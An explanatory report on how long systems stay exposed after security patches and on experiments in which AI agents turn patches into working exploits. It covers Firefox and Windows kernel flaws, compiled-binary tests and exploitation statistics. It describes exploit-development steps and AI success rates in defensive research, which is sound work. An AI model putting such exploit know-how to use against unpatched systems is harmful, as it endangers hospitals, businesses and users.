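# Patching against AI-written exploits: forecasting how long systems stay exposed

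## How a patched flaw still leads to attacks

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do what the program's owner did not allow, such as reading private files or running commands on a machine over the internet. An exploit is a program or procedure that uses such a flaw. Vendors fix flaws by releasing patches, but a patch protects a computer only after someone installs it. Attackers do a great deal of harm between a patch's release and its installation. AI systems can now turn some patches into working exploits within hours, so this delay matters more than it used to, and researchers have begun to forecast how long it lasts.

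### The life of a flaw

Most flaws begin as a programmer's mistake, which can go unnoticed in released software for years. Someone who finds the flaw and wants it fixed usually reports it privately to the vendor. The vendor writes and releases a patch, and around the same time the vendor or the finder publishes a description of the flaw, a step known as disclosure. Exploitation can begin at any point after the flaw is first discovered, since the first finder may be an attacker. Installation comes last and happens on different days across perhaps millions of systems.

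The flaw usually gets an identifier, such as CVE-2017-0145, on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, which the American non-profit MITRE runs. People in the field call the catalogued flaw itself "a CVE". Entries then pass into the National Vulnerability Database of the US standards agency NIST, which, as *Cyber Autonomy* (2020) explains, describes how severe each flaw is. The usual measure is a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score reflects factors such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network and how much damage would follow, but it does not estimate how likely an attack is.

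The fix usually comes before the disclosure. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) found that the fix came first in about 86 percent of the timelines it reconstructed, and the disclosure came first in about 6 percent. Some of the exceptions are deliberate. According to *On the Threat of npm Vulnerable Dependencies in Node.js Applications* (2020), the team behind npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, gave maintainers 45 days to supply a fix, after which it could publish the flaw without one.

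A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before a fix is available, named for the number of days the vendor has known about it. It becomes an N-day once it is public and fixed but still open on systems that lack the fix. The patch gap is the time between when attackers can see a fix and when a given system has it. This gap is an old problem. *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) described a computer system as moving between hardened, vulnerable and compromised states, where a single missing security correction is enough to make it vulnerable. The paper's case studies showed that systems stayed vulnerable long after fixes were available.

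This process is hard to measure because few of the dates are public. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) gathered open records on 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. They could date the disclosure for 98 percent of them but found dated evidence of a patch for only 15.7 percent. They could not find the date when someone told the vendor for any of them.

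### What attackers learn from a fix

Anyone who has the code from before and after a patch can compare the two versions to find what changed, a technique called patch diffing. If the new version checks the length of an input that the old version copied unchecked, the attacker learns which part of the program is at fault and roughly what to send it, an input that is too long. With open-source software, the attacker can read the change directly. With closed products such as Windows, the attacker has to compare compiled machine code, which is slower. Either way, the attacker has to search only a few functions instead of the whole program. This is why Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, consider N-days in some ways more dangerous than zero-days.

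Attackers may even see a fix before users can install it. In *How Open Should Open Source Be?*, Barth, Li and colleagues (2011) studied Firefox, whose developers put each fix in a public code repository, where it waited for the next release. The repository received an average of 38.6 changes a day, of which 0.34 fixed a security flaw. Contrary to conventional wisdom, the other changes did not hide the security fixes well. Change descriptions cited bug numbers, and the public bug tracker blocked access to reports about security flaws, so an attacker could look up each number and see which reports were blocked. This was enough to identify a security fix on 260 of 300 days of Firefox 3 development.

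Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, responded by disguising the descriptions. Barth and colleagues then trained an off-the-shelf classifier on the details that remained visible, which were each change's author, files, size and timing. They calculated that an attacker who read the two top-ranked changes each day would add 148 days of vulnerability over a 229-day period. After a release, by contrast, the quickest four-fifths of users took 3.4 days on average to update. The researchers did not try to write exploits, so the 148 days measure how long an attacker could have known of a flaw, but not necessarily exploited it. They recommended keeping security fixes private until release. For the Firefox fixes that Xiao and colleagues examined in 2026, the median wait between the public code change and the release was still 19 days.

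Disclosure also brings in attackers who would never have found the flaw themselves. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite a study by Bilge and Dumitraş, who used telemetry from 11 million computers to examine 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. Those early attacks lasted 312 days on average. Once the flaws became public, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

### Why exploits were scarce

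An attacker who knows where a flaw lies still needs a working exploit to take control of a system. Exploit developers normally start with a proof of concept, which is code that triggers the flaw, often only by crashing the program. To take control, they have to arrange the program's memory so that the flaw does something useful, and get past the operating system's protections, often by chaining several flaws together. The exploit then has to work on machines whose exact configuration they cannot see. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) calls each exploit a "bespoke artifact" for this reason, and adds that AI may soon change the economics.

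The best-known figures on how long people took to develop exploits come from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) draws on records of 207 exploits spanning 2002 to 2016 from a private group it calls BUSBY. The report uses "zero-day" for any flaw without a public fix, whether or not anyone has attacked it. Some of BUSBY's researchers had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products. Three analysts used the exploit code and its documentation to determine when a researcher had found a flaw and judged it worth exploiting, and when the first reliable, fully working exploit existed. The median interval between these dates was 22 days across 159 exploits. Almost a third took a week or less, 71 percent took no more than 31 days, and 10 percent took more than 90. The range was one to 955 days.

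Ablon and Bogart describe this as "relatively fast", and exploit developers told them that finding a flaw generally takes longer. But a patch spares attackers most of that search. Even so, 22 days gave defenders useful time. If attackers had started on the day of each patch and worked at BUSBY's pace, an organisation that installed patches within two weeks would have done so before more than half of the exploits were ready.

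The number measures calendar time, not hours of work, so it can include months when a developer had shelved a difficult flaw until a customer asked for it. Where the records gave only the month of discovery, the analysts assumed the first day, which can lengthen the interval by up to 30 days. The larger problem is that every record came from one unnamed supplier, another 20 to 30 exploits were left out because they were operationally sensitive, and outsiders cannot re-examine any of the data. A group that sells exploits also has an interest in what the public believes about them. Ablon and Bogart caution that their findings apply only to similar data.

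That objection weakens the study's claims about how rarely two parties find the same flaw more than it weakens the figures on development time. The developers' skill is more likely to have distorted those figures. They were specialists with a stock of reusable components, working on flaws they had mostly found themselves, and the median for ordinary criminals starting from somebody else's patch may have been quite different. So 22 days is only a rough figure for how long experts took to write an exploit before AI.

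There were few experts of this kind. People in the business gave Ablon and Bogart estimates of 300 to 3,000 top-tier researchers, with at least ten times as many who could find bugs but not turn them into dependable exploits. An exploit's price depended mostly on how scarce these experts were and how much the buyer valued the exploit, and comparatively little on labour. The specialists' work also showed that severity ratings can be wrong, because they depend on what people know about a flaw when they score it. BUSBY had exploited a serious memory flaw whose CVE entry listed it as a medium-severity bug that could only knock a service offline.

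*Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) reports that exploit kits, the packaged tools behind millions of attacks, had settled at around three or four exploits each, and that attackers reused the same exploits for almost two years before replacing them at scale. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) explains this pattern by what an attack earns, which is the profit per victim multiplied by the number of victims, minus a large up-front cost. Attackers therefore favoured software that nearly everyone runs and ways of making money that work on nearly anyone, such as encrypting files for ransom. Programs with few users were mostly safe because attacking them would not have earned enough to cover the up-front cost.

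### WannaCry, and the rest of an attack

The WannaCry outbreak of 2017 is the standard example of an N-day attack, but it is unusual because the exploit existed before the patch. On 14 March Microsoft released a bulletin, MS17-010, that fixed a flaw in SMB, the Windows file-sharing protocol. The US National Security Agency already had an exploit for the flaw, called EternalBlue. The International Business Times reported in *WannaCry Ransomware Attack* that the agency had warned Microsoft after learning that the exploit had been stolen. On 14 April a group known as the Shadow Brokers published a large set of such tools, according to *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA. Microsoft said in *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) that it had already patched EternalBlue. WannaCry began to spread on 12 May,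 59 days after the patch.

The WannaCry worm reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run National Health Service hospitals and other services, and locked 34 of them out of devices. The health service estimated that more than 19,000 appointments were cancelled. Its IT body had sent alerts in March and April telling organisations to patch. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, but lacked the update. Only a minority ran the obsolete Windows XP. The auditors noted that properly managed firewalls would have kept the worm out of these organisations whether or not they had patched.

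Xiao and colleagues list the 59 days among their examples of how slowly attackers once turned patches into attacks. The figure is a misleading measure of exploit writing, because the exploit was older than the patch and nobody had to reverse-engineer MS17-010. WannaCry was also not the first program to use the leaked code. Adylkuzz, which hijacks computers to mine cryptocurrency, had been spreading by the same route since at least 2 May and possibly since 24 April, according to the security firm Proofpoint in *Adylkuzz Cryptocurrency Mining Malware Spreading for Weeks Via EternalBlue/DoublePulsar*. The dates do show how long criminals needed for everything else once they had a free exploit. Adylkuzz began spreading 10 to 18 days after the leak, and WannaCry 28 days after it.

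An attack takes a good deal of work beyond the exploit. Microsoft (2017) found that WannaCry had one component that broke into other computers and another that encrypted files for a $300 ransom in Bitcoin. The first scanned the local network and random internet addresses for machines to attack, then installed the second on any it entered. The people behind Adylkuzz used the same exploit to make money in a different way, and one of their several payment accounts received just over $22,000. Ablon and Bogart distinguish an exploit, which provides the initial access, from an implant, which keeps that access and does something with it. In a targeted break-in, the attacker must also pick a victim, get the exploit to a machine that will run it, move from there to the systems that hold something valuable, and avoid notice throughout. Some intruders need no exploit because an employee gives them a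 password in reply to a deceptive email.

Faster exploit writing removes one delay among several, although Xiao and colleagues regard exploit writing as the step that scarce expertise held back most. How much it increases exposure, meaning the days a system spends unpatched after a working exploit exists, depends on when the defender patches. If an exploit that used to appear 22 days after the patch now appears after one, an office that patches on day 10 goes from no exposure to nine days of it. A hospital scanner that waits until day 200 goes from 178 days to 199. The scanner gains more days, but it was already exposed for months, whereas the office loses the protection that prompt patching used to give it.

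Neither count depends on whether anybody attacks. The scanner may run software so uncommon that no criminal would have paid for an exploit against it in the past. A much lower price could change that, even if the hospital patches just as it did before.

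## How soon and how often disclosed flaws are exploited

Time-to-exploit is the time from a flaw's disclosure, or the release of its patch, to the first known attack that uses it. Three security companies publish widely quoted figures for it, and all three sets have fallen, but their levels differ. One company reports that in 2025 the first attack came, on average, a week before the patch, while another found that half the flaws newly exploited that year had been public for about four months or more.

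Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, has the longest series of figures on the average number of days between a patch's release and the first reported attack, with attacks before the patch counted as negative. The average was 63 days for 2018–19 and 44 days for 2020 to early 2021, according to *Time-To-Exploit*, a news summary from SoS-VO, an American research network. It was 32 days for 2021–22 and five for 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) gives minus 1 day for 2024. Kutscher (2026), in Mandiant's annual review, *M-Trends 2026*, estimates minus 7 days for 2025.

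The other two companies start from the day a flaw's CVE entry appears. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026) measures how long CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, takes to add a flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs), which are flaws that attackers are known to have used. VulnCheck keeps its own, larger KEV catalogue and looks for the earliest evidence of exploitation. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's median time fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Some news coverage mistakenly called this figure an average.

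Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, who work from open records, arrive at a much longer delay than any of these companies.

| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Flaws counted | Statistic | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Patch release | First reported attack | Exploited flaws it could date (138 for 2023) | Mean | 63 (2018–19), 44, 32, 5 (2023), −1, −7 (2025) |
| Rapid7 | CVE publication | Listing by CISA | Flaws scoring 7–10 for severity, published in the year and later listed | Median | 8.5 (2024), 5.0 (2025) |
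| Rapid7 | CVE publication | Listing by CISA | The same flaws | Mean | 61.0 (2024), 28.5 (2025) |
| Garrity, for VulnCheck | CVE publication | Earliest evidence of exploitation | Newly exploited flaws of any age | Median | 120 (2025), 80 (first half of 2026) |
| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | First public disclosure | Earliest dated record of exploitation | 2,389 flaws whose record came after disclosure | Median | 298 |

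### Zero-days and old flaws

A mean of minus 7 days and a median of 80 can both be right because Mandiant's sample includes many zero-days, which count as negative numbers. Zero-days made up 97 of the 138 flaws in its 2023 study, and the other 41 were N-days. The mean therefore depends heavily on how many zero-days there are and how early investigators think the attacks began.

Suppose, as an invented example, that attackers use 70 percent of flaws an average of 10 days before the patch and the other 30 percent an average of 40 days after it. The mean is 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × 40 = 5 days, Mandiant's figure for 2023. If investigators then trace the zero-day attacks further back, to an average of 27 days before the patch, the mean becomes 0.7 × (−27) + 0.3 × 40, or about −7 days, Mandiant's figure for 2025. The mean has fallen by about 12 days, even though attackers take just as long to exploit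 patched flaws and patching quickly protects an organisation just as much.

CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* notes that the zero-day share rose from 61 or 62 percent in earlier years to 70 percent in 2023, and suggests that companies had become better at spotting such attacks. Part of the rise may therefore reflect better detection rather than a change in what attackers were doing.

Old flaws raise the average. Mandiant's first study, *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020), examined 60 flaws that attackers exploited, or that received a CVE number, between early 2018 and the third quarter of 2019. Two of them had CVE numbers from 2010 and 2012, but the first known attacks on them came in 2019. If their patches date from the same years as their CVE numbers, the delays were roughly nine and seven years. Averaged over 60 flaws, these two delays alone would add about 97 days to the mean,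 more than the 63 days that Mandiant reported for the period. Either the zero-days offset much of this increase or Mandiant excluded such extreme cases from its average.

The later studies covered only flaws disclosed during each study's period, so they could not include nine-year delays. Some of the fall from 63 days may therefore come from Mandiant changing which flaws it counted.

The N-days on their own show much less acceleration. In the 2018–19 study, attackers first exploited about 25 of the 60 flaws after the patch, and about 16 of those 25 (64 percent) within a month. CPO Magazine reports 56 percent for 2023. The samples are small and were selected differently, but they give no sign that the share exploited within a month had grown. Instead, the slow cases mostly disappeared. In earlier years, at least a quarter of the exploited flaws went more than six months before anyone saw an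 attack, while only two N-days did in 2023.

VulnCheck's median is longer because it includes flaws of any age, as long as evidence of their exploitation first appeared in the period. An old flaw in a ten-year-old camera counts as much as a zero-day in a new firewall. Of the 495 flaws first known to be exploited in the first half of 2026, 55 had been public for more than four years.

### Listing dates

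Most public records of exploitation lack the date of the attack. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that 2,401 of their 3,756 exploitation dates were the days on which a catalogue listed the flaw. Only 875 came from a first detection by a honeypot or similar sensor, a system set up to attract or record attacks. Catalogues also add flaws in bulk. CISA listed 287 on the day its catalogue opened in November 2021, and attacks on some of them must have begun long before. Across all of Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's sources, 1,041 dates fell on days when a catalogue listed a backlog or their own database imported one.

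A small labelling decision can change the results a great deal. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's first attempt, a collector recorded the publication of exploit code as an attack, and these records accounted for 40 percent of the exploitation dates. After they corrected the error, the number of flaws apparently exploited before disclosure fell from 458 to 86.

CISA's listings are also selective, because the agency serves American federal bodies. It added 245 flaws in 2025, while VulnCheck identified 884, according to Garrity's earlier *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026). VulnCheck often had evidence of exploitation days, months or years before CISA did. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that attackers began using five new flaws in OpenEMR, a free medical-records system, against VulnCheck's decoy servers within 24 hours of the flaws' CVE assignment in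 November 2026. CISA's catalogue still contained none of the five on 4 December.

Rapid7's interval depends on CISA as well as on attackers, so the median would fall if CISA confirmed and listed the same attacks sooner. Rapid7 interprets the drop from 8.5 days to 5.0 as faster exploitation, but VulnCheck found that time-to-exploit in 2025 was highly consistent with 2024. VulnCheck used its own catalogue, which added more than three times as many flaws that year as CISA's did.

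### Attacks that have not happened yet

Another reason to doubt that delays are falling is what statisticians call right truncation. If an analyst groups flaws by year of publication and measures how long attackers took to exploit them, the data for the most recent year will leave out flaws that attackers exploit only later. The analyst has found only the shorter delays so far, so exploitation in recent years looks faster than it really is.

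Imagine that vendors publish a batch of flaws every 1 January and that attackers eventually exploit 100 flaws from each batch. The attackers never change their habits. They exploit 35 of the 100 after 10 days, 10 after 50 days, 15 after 200 days, 20 after 500 days and 20 after 1,000 days. An analyst compares three batches on 31 December 2025:

| Published | Days of follow-up | Exploited flaws found | Median delay (days) | Mean delay (days) |
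|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2023 | 1,095 | 100 | 200 | 339 |
| 1 January 2024 | 730 | 80 | 50 | 173 |
| 1 January 2025 | 364 | 60 | 10 | 64 |

The median appears to fall from 200 days to 10, and the mean falls by four-fifths, only because the analyst has had less time to observe the 2025 batch. Forty of that batch's attacks have not happened yet.

The analyst can correct for this by following every batch for the same length of time. If the analyst counts only attacks in the first 364 days after publication, each batch yields 60 exploited flaws, with a median time to attack of 10 days and a mean of 64, so the apparent acceleration disappears. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), which describes an early exploit-prediction model, likewise uses a 12-month window after publication and includes only flaws observed for all of it. But this method leaves out attacks that come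 after the window, and the analyst has to wait a year before including the newest flaws.

Rapid7's figures are open to this bias. It selected flaws published in each calendar year and later listed by CISA, and it gives no common cut-off for the listings. If it counted everything up to the time of writing, the flaws from 2024 had a year longer to collect late listings. A few of these would be enough to explain the fall in the mean. If the 2024 mean of 61 days covers the 71 flaws that Rapid7 counts as exploited for that year, five listings made 15 months after publication would have been enough to raise it from about 31 days, which is close to the 28.5 reported for 2025. The median is much less sensitive to a few late cases, so its fall of three and a half days is better evidence of a real but small change.

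The same problem affects Mandiant's 2023 figures, which came out in 2024. A flaw disclosed in December 2023 had at most a year to be exploited and counted as a slow case. Truncation can't explain everything in these figures, since even those flaws had time to pass the six-month mark if Mandiant collected its data late enough. But it would produce the pattern Mandiant saw, in which early exploitation hardly changed and slow exploitation became rare.

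### The first half of 2026

VulnCheck's latest study avoids the simplest form of this bias because it groups flaws by when evidence of exploitation appeared. A flaw from 2020 that attackers first used in 2026 counts in 2026. The full edition, *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), breaks down the 495 flaws by the delay before exploitation and compares them with the 884 from 2025. The percentages for 2025 are calculated from its counts.

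| Time from CVE publication to evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29.0%) | 116 (23.4%) |
| 1–31 days | 80 (9.0%) | 75 (15.2%) |
| 32–365 days | 228 (25.8%) | 156 (31.5%) |
| 1–2 years | 92 (10.4%) | 56 (11.3%) |
| 2–4 years | 117 (13.2%) | 37 (7.5%) |
| More than 4 years | 111 (12.6%) | 55 (11.1%) |

The combined share in the first two rows barely changed. Attackers had exploited 38 percent of the 2025 flaws within 31 days of publication, and 39 percent of the 2026 flaws. The median fell from 120 days to 80 because there were more flaws between one month and one year old and fewer between two and four years old. These figures do not suggest that attackers are racing to exploit flaws in the first few days.

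Garrity also compared flaws by publication date with an equal follow-up of 31 days, which is the right way to test whether early exploitation has changed. VulnCheck added about 200 flaws published in the first half of 2026 to its catalogue within that time, compared with 196 in the comparable group from 2024 and 194 from 2025. Early exploitation had hardly grown, even though far more flaws were available to exploit.

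One row does suggest that public flaws are being exploited faster. VulnCheck found 75 flaws that were first exploited 1 to 31 days after publication in six months of 2026, nearly as many as in all of 2025. This change is too large to put down to chance, and quicker exploit writing should show up first in this range. However, the share of flaws exploited on or before publication fell by almost as much as the 1-to-31-day share rose, so the cause may be that some flaws received their CVE entries slightly earlier relative to the first attack.

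The boundary between the first two rows is blurry. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine, for *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026), that attackers exploited some flaws after vendors had disclosed them in public advisories but before the CVE entries appeared. VulnCheck counts such a flaw as exploited on or before publication, even though it may never have been a zero-day. The share in that row was 23.6 percent in 2024, so the fall in the first half of 2026 reversed most of the rise in 2025.

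The mix of software in the catalogue also changed. Content management systems, which run websites, accounted for 163 of the 884 flaws in 2025 and 163 of the 495 in the first half of 2026. Many of these flaws were in WordPress plugins. Specialist firms watch these plugins closely, and one, Patchstack, was the first to report exploitation of 70 flaws in the half-year. Attackers exploit different kinds of software at different speeds, so a shift this large could change the overall median by itself.

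A growing supply of new flaws can also lower the median. If the number of flaws published this year doubles and attackers still exploit the same fraction at every age, attacks on new flaws will double while attacks on old ones stay the same. The typical exploited flaw will then be newer, even though attackers are no faster. VulnCheck's count of CVEs rose by 45 percent from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, so this effect could be large.

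### The share that attackers use

Very few disclosed flaws ever appear in a catalogue of exploited ones. According to Garrity's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), VulnCheck's 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 equalled 1.4 percent of the CVEs published in the same months, down from 1.9 percent a year earlier. The ratio peaked at 2.7 percent in the second half of 2023 and has fallen because publication has grown faster than exploitation. In the latest half-year, newly exploited flaws rose by 10 percent, while published CVEs rose by 45 percent.

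This ratio does not measure the chance that attackers will use a given flaw, because the numerator includes flaws from many earlier years while the denominator includes only new ones. The denominator also grows when more organisations gain the right to issue CVE numbers, which is why the makers of the Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, decline to divide one count by the other. VulnCheck's *2026 Exploit Intelligence Report* (2026) gives a more direct figure, finding that attackers had exploited about 1 percent of 2025's CVEs by the end of that year. That share will rise as attackers exploit more of those flaws in later years.

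Rapid7 reports the opposite trend. Among flaws with severity scores of 7 to 10, it counted 7 published in 2022 that were exploited, 71 published in 2024 and 146 published in 2025. The share exploited rose from under 0.1 percent to 0.8 percent. Right truncation can't explain this rise, because missing late attacks would make the latest year look too low. But more complete recording probably explains some of it, since a change in attackers' behaviour alone is unlikely to have caused a twentyfold increase in three years. VulnCheck's broader catalogue gives a better idea of the overall level of exploitation. Neither series is enough to establish whether serious new flaws have become more likely to be exploited.

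The number of exploited flaws matters more to defenders than the percentage of disclosed flaws that are exploited. When 10,000 harmless flaws join the CVE list, the percentage falls, but a hospital still has to patch the flaws that attackers use, and it has to find them in a longer list. Microsoft's monthly update for July 2026 covered a record 622 flaws, up from 206 in June, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026).

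### What the figures say about AI

AI agents did not start the fall in time-to-exploit. Mandiant's average had dropped from 63 days to 44 by early 2021, well before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. It was down to five days by 2023, when language models were still poor at long technical tasks, so 58 of the 70 days of decline to 2025 had already happened. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not regard even 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. Rapid7 sees AI as part of the recent acceleration, but also points to a criminal market in which specialists break in and sell the access to others.

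Garrity identified 1,061 CVEs credited to AI-assisted discovery, using a tracker from the University of California, Berkeley, and his own list of flaws credited to Anthropic. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent. He compares this with 1.4 percent for all flaws and concludes that AI-discovered flaws are not inherently more likely to be exploited.

The comparison is rough because at least 148 of the 495 exploited flaws had been public for more than a year, whereas most of the AI discoveries were recent. Excluding those older flaws lowers the general ratio to about 1 percent, slightly below the ratio for AI-discovered flaws. But the AI ratio is based on only 14 cases, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.2 percent. So far, the data rule out a large difference between the two groups, but not a moderate one in either direction.

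Attackers have also had little time to exploit the AI-discovered flaws. Anthropic's bug-finding programme, Project Glasswing, began in April 2026, and Microsoft's and OpenAI's equivalents followed in May, according to CyberScoop. Flaws found through them had at most a few months of follow-up by the end of June, and many were not yet public. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings, but Garrity could trace only 126 published CVEs to them, and attackers had exploited one of those. Of 1,611 findings that he tracked against a 90-day disclosure deadline, 27 had patches by 21 July. Attackers can't diff a patch before it is released, so defenders will be tested on the remaining findings only as the fixes come out.

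More importantly, the 1.3 percent figure describes who found a flaw, but the danger of AI-written exploits arises after a flaw is found. An attacker can use AI to exploit a flaw that a person discovered, and the KEV catalogues do not systematically record how exploits were written. The steady count of about 200 flaws exploited within 31 days is more relevant, and is good evidence that AI had not caused a surge in the number of flaws under early attack by mid-2026. But the catalogue counts a flaw once, whether attackers use it to break into three machines or 300,000, and whether the first attack comes on day 2 or day 30. Attackers could have used AI to reach more victims, or to start weeks sooner, without changing that count.

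## How AI turns a patch into a working exploit: the experiments

The clearest evidence of how well AI writes exploits comes from experiments in which researchers give an AI system a patch or a known flaw and check whether it produces a working exploit. In most of the tests published in 2026, the best system succeeded on between a fifth and a half of the flaws, usually within hours and for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars per exploit. AI systems trigger flaws far more reliably than they exploit them. Most of the tests also leave out some obstacles a real attacker would face.

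### The steps from patch to exploit

An attacker uses patch diffing to work out what the flaw was, then writes a proof of concept that triggers it. Gaining control is usually the hardest part, because the attacker has to turn a crash into a way of reading or changing chosen parts of memory, then use that to run their own code. Finally, the attacker checks that the exploit works on the old version and fails on the new one, because an exploit that works on both relies on some other flaw.

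An AI system does this work as an agent, meaning that a language model issues commands to a computer, reads the output and decides what to do next, often for hundreds of rounds. It can run the program in a debugger, see why an attempt failed and try again. The software that connects the model to the computer is called a harness. Researchers usually cap the time, rounds or tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes).

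### Automatic exploits in 2008

Part of this process was automated long before language models could write code. *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, 2008) described a system that produced exploits from Windows patches. Programmers often fix a flaw by adding a check on the program's input, so an input that fails the new check will probably harm the unpatched version.

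Their running example is a program that takes an even number x and reserves x + 2 units of memory. The computer stores numbers in 32 bits, so sums wrap around to zero at 2³². If x is 2³² − 2, the sum s is 0, and the program reserves far too little memory. The patch adds a check that s is larger than x. To find a harmful input, the system writes down what must be true for an input to reach the check and fail it:

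x mod 2 = 0, s = (x + 2) mod 2³², and s ≤ x.

It passes these conditions to a solver, a program that finds values satisfying them. The solver returns x = 2³² − 2, and the system then runs the old program on that value to confirm that it misbehaves.

The method worked on all five Microsoft flaws in the experiment, taking between 28 seconds and about six minutes for each, including the time to compare the two versions. It could only handle fixes that added a check, so it had nothing to solve if a programmer fixed an overflow by enlarging the memory area instead. The solver also ran out of memory when the conditions covered too much of a program.

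Here too, "exploit" was defined loosely, as any input that made the program break a safety rule. One of the five exploits froze the computer, one revealed protected files, and three at first only caused a crash. Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) objected that a working exploit takes many steps and that the system automated only one of them. This is slightly too harsh, because Brumley and colleagues did gain control through the three crashing flaws. They launched the attack repeatedly until the program's memory happened to be arranged as the exploit expected. The system itself could not work out that arrangement, and language models have recently improved most at this step.

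### Anthropic's tests on Firefox and Windows

Xiao and colleagues tested six Anthropic models, with the safeguards on the public ones turned off. The strongest was Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had restricted who could use it, largely because of its skill at writing exploits, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*.

For Firefox, Xiao and colleagues used 18 security patches to SpiderMonkey, the part of the browser that runs JavaScript from web pages. Each model received the code change, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and a vulnerable and a fixed build of SpiderMonkey, both set up to report memory errors. The researchers removed Mozilla's test for the flaw, which could have shown how to trigger it, and withheld the advisory and the bug report. The models had no internet access and got three attempts at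 each flaw, with three million tokens per attempt.

A proof of concept counted only if it crashed the vulnerable build and not the fixed one. Mythos Preview produced one for 14 of the 18 patches. The first took about 12 minutes, and 13 were done within 40 minutes. Claude Opus 4.8, a public model, did so for 11 patches, and the older Opus 4.5 for two.

The models then had three attempts to turn each proof of concept into an exploit. An exploit passed if it read a random secret from a file that JavaScript code should not be able to reach and failed on the fixed build. Mythos Preview built eight exploits, the first in just under an hour and the last after about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 built two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each, and the other models built none. These fixes took a median of 19 days to reach users, so an attacker with Mythos Preview could typically have had an exploit more than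 two weeks before anyone could install the update.

These times are best cases. The researchers reported the fastest of the three attempts. They also timed each flaw from the start of its own attempt, so the 12-hour figure holds only if an attacker works on all the flaws at once. The attacker must also pick out the security fixes from Mozilla's other code changes, although the earlier Firefox research found this fairly easy.

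Xiao and colleagues' harder test, on closed-source software, used 21 flaws from January and February 2026 in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. All were newer than the models' training data. The models received the compiled files from before and after the patch, a comparison of the two versions, a reconstruction of the old version's code, Microsoft's public list of function names and the advisory. The models worked on a copy of Windows Server 2025 as a user with few privileges. A proof of concept had to crash Windows, and a full exploit had to give the user SYSTEM privileges, meaning full control of the machine. The researchers' software rebuilt each submission and ran it on a fresh machine, and another language model checked for cheating.

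Again with three attempts per flaw, Mythos Preview crashed Windows through 18 of the 21 flaws within six hours, for about $2,200 in total. Opus 4.8 managed 15, and Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 managed 13 each. Only Mythos Preview produced full exploits, building eight for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. In several attempts, Opus 4.8 could read and write kernel memory but could not turn this into full control.

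Microsoft's advisories rate how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, and they rated 14 of the 21 "Exploitation Less Likely" or "Exploitation Unlikely". Mythos Preview produced proofs of concept for 13 of these 14, compared with five of the other seven, so in this small sample the ratings did not help predict which flaws it could trigger. It also built a full exploit for one flaw rated unlikely. Xiao and colleagues think Microsoft has calibrated the ratings to human researchers and may need to change them. But most of this evidence is crashes, while the ratings concern exploitation, so a fair test would compare how many full exploits, and eventually real attacks, came from each group. Even so, an organisation that delays a patch because of a low rating is relying on exploits being hard to write, and they are getting easier to write.

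Xiao and colleagues conclude that one person with no special expertise can now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon. Their results suggest that it takes closer to a day and produces exploits for fewer than half of the patches, using a harness that experts built. The sample had only 18 Firefox flaws, so the success rate on similar flaws could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to two-thirds. These corrections are still small compared with the overall change. The specialists in the RAND study took a median of 22 days, and that figure also counted only the exploits they finished.

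### Compiled programs and unannounced fixes

Unlike the Windows test, which gave the models function names and an advisory, *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) withheld both. For each of 100 known flaws from 53 open-source projects, agents received only the compiled old and new versions, without any names or debugging information. An attack counted as an exploit only if it retrieved a secret from a separate system running the old version. The researchers also read the agents' records to rule out cheating.

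OpenAI's GPT-5.6 triggered 88 of the 100 flaws and completed 20 exploits, at an average of $28 and about two hours per task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 triggered 85 but completed only six exploits. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, triggered 64 and exploited none. On the 22 tasks where at least one agent completed an exploit, Opus 5 got no further than a crash on 13 and Kimi K3 on 17. Finding the flaw from the patch was no longer the main difficulty for any of the three.

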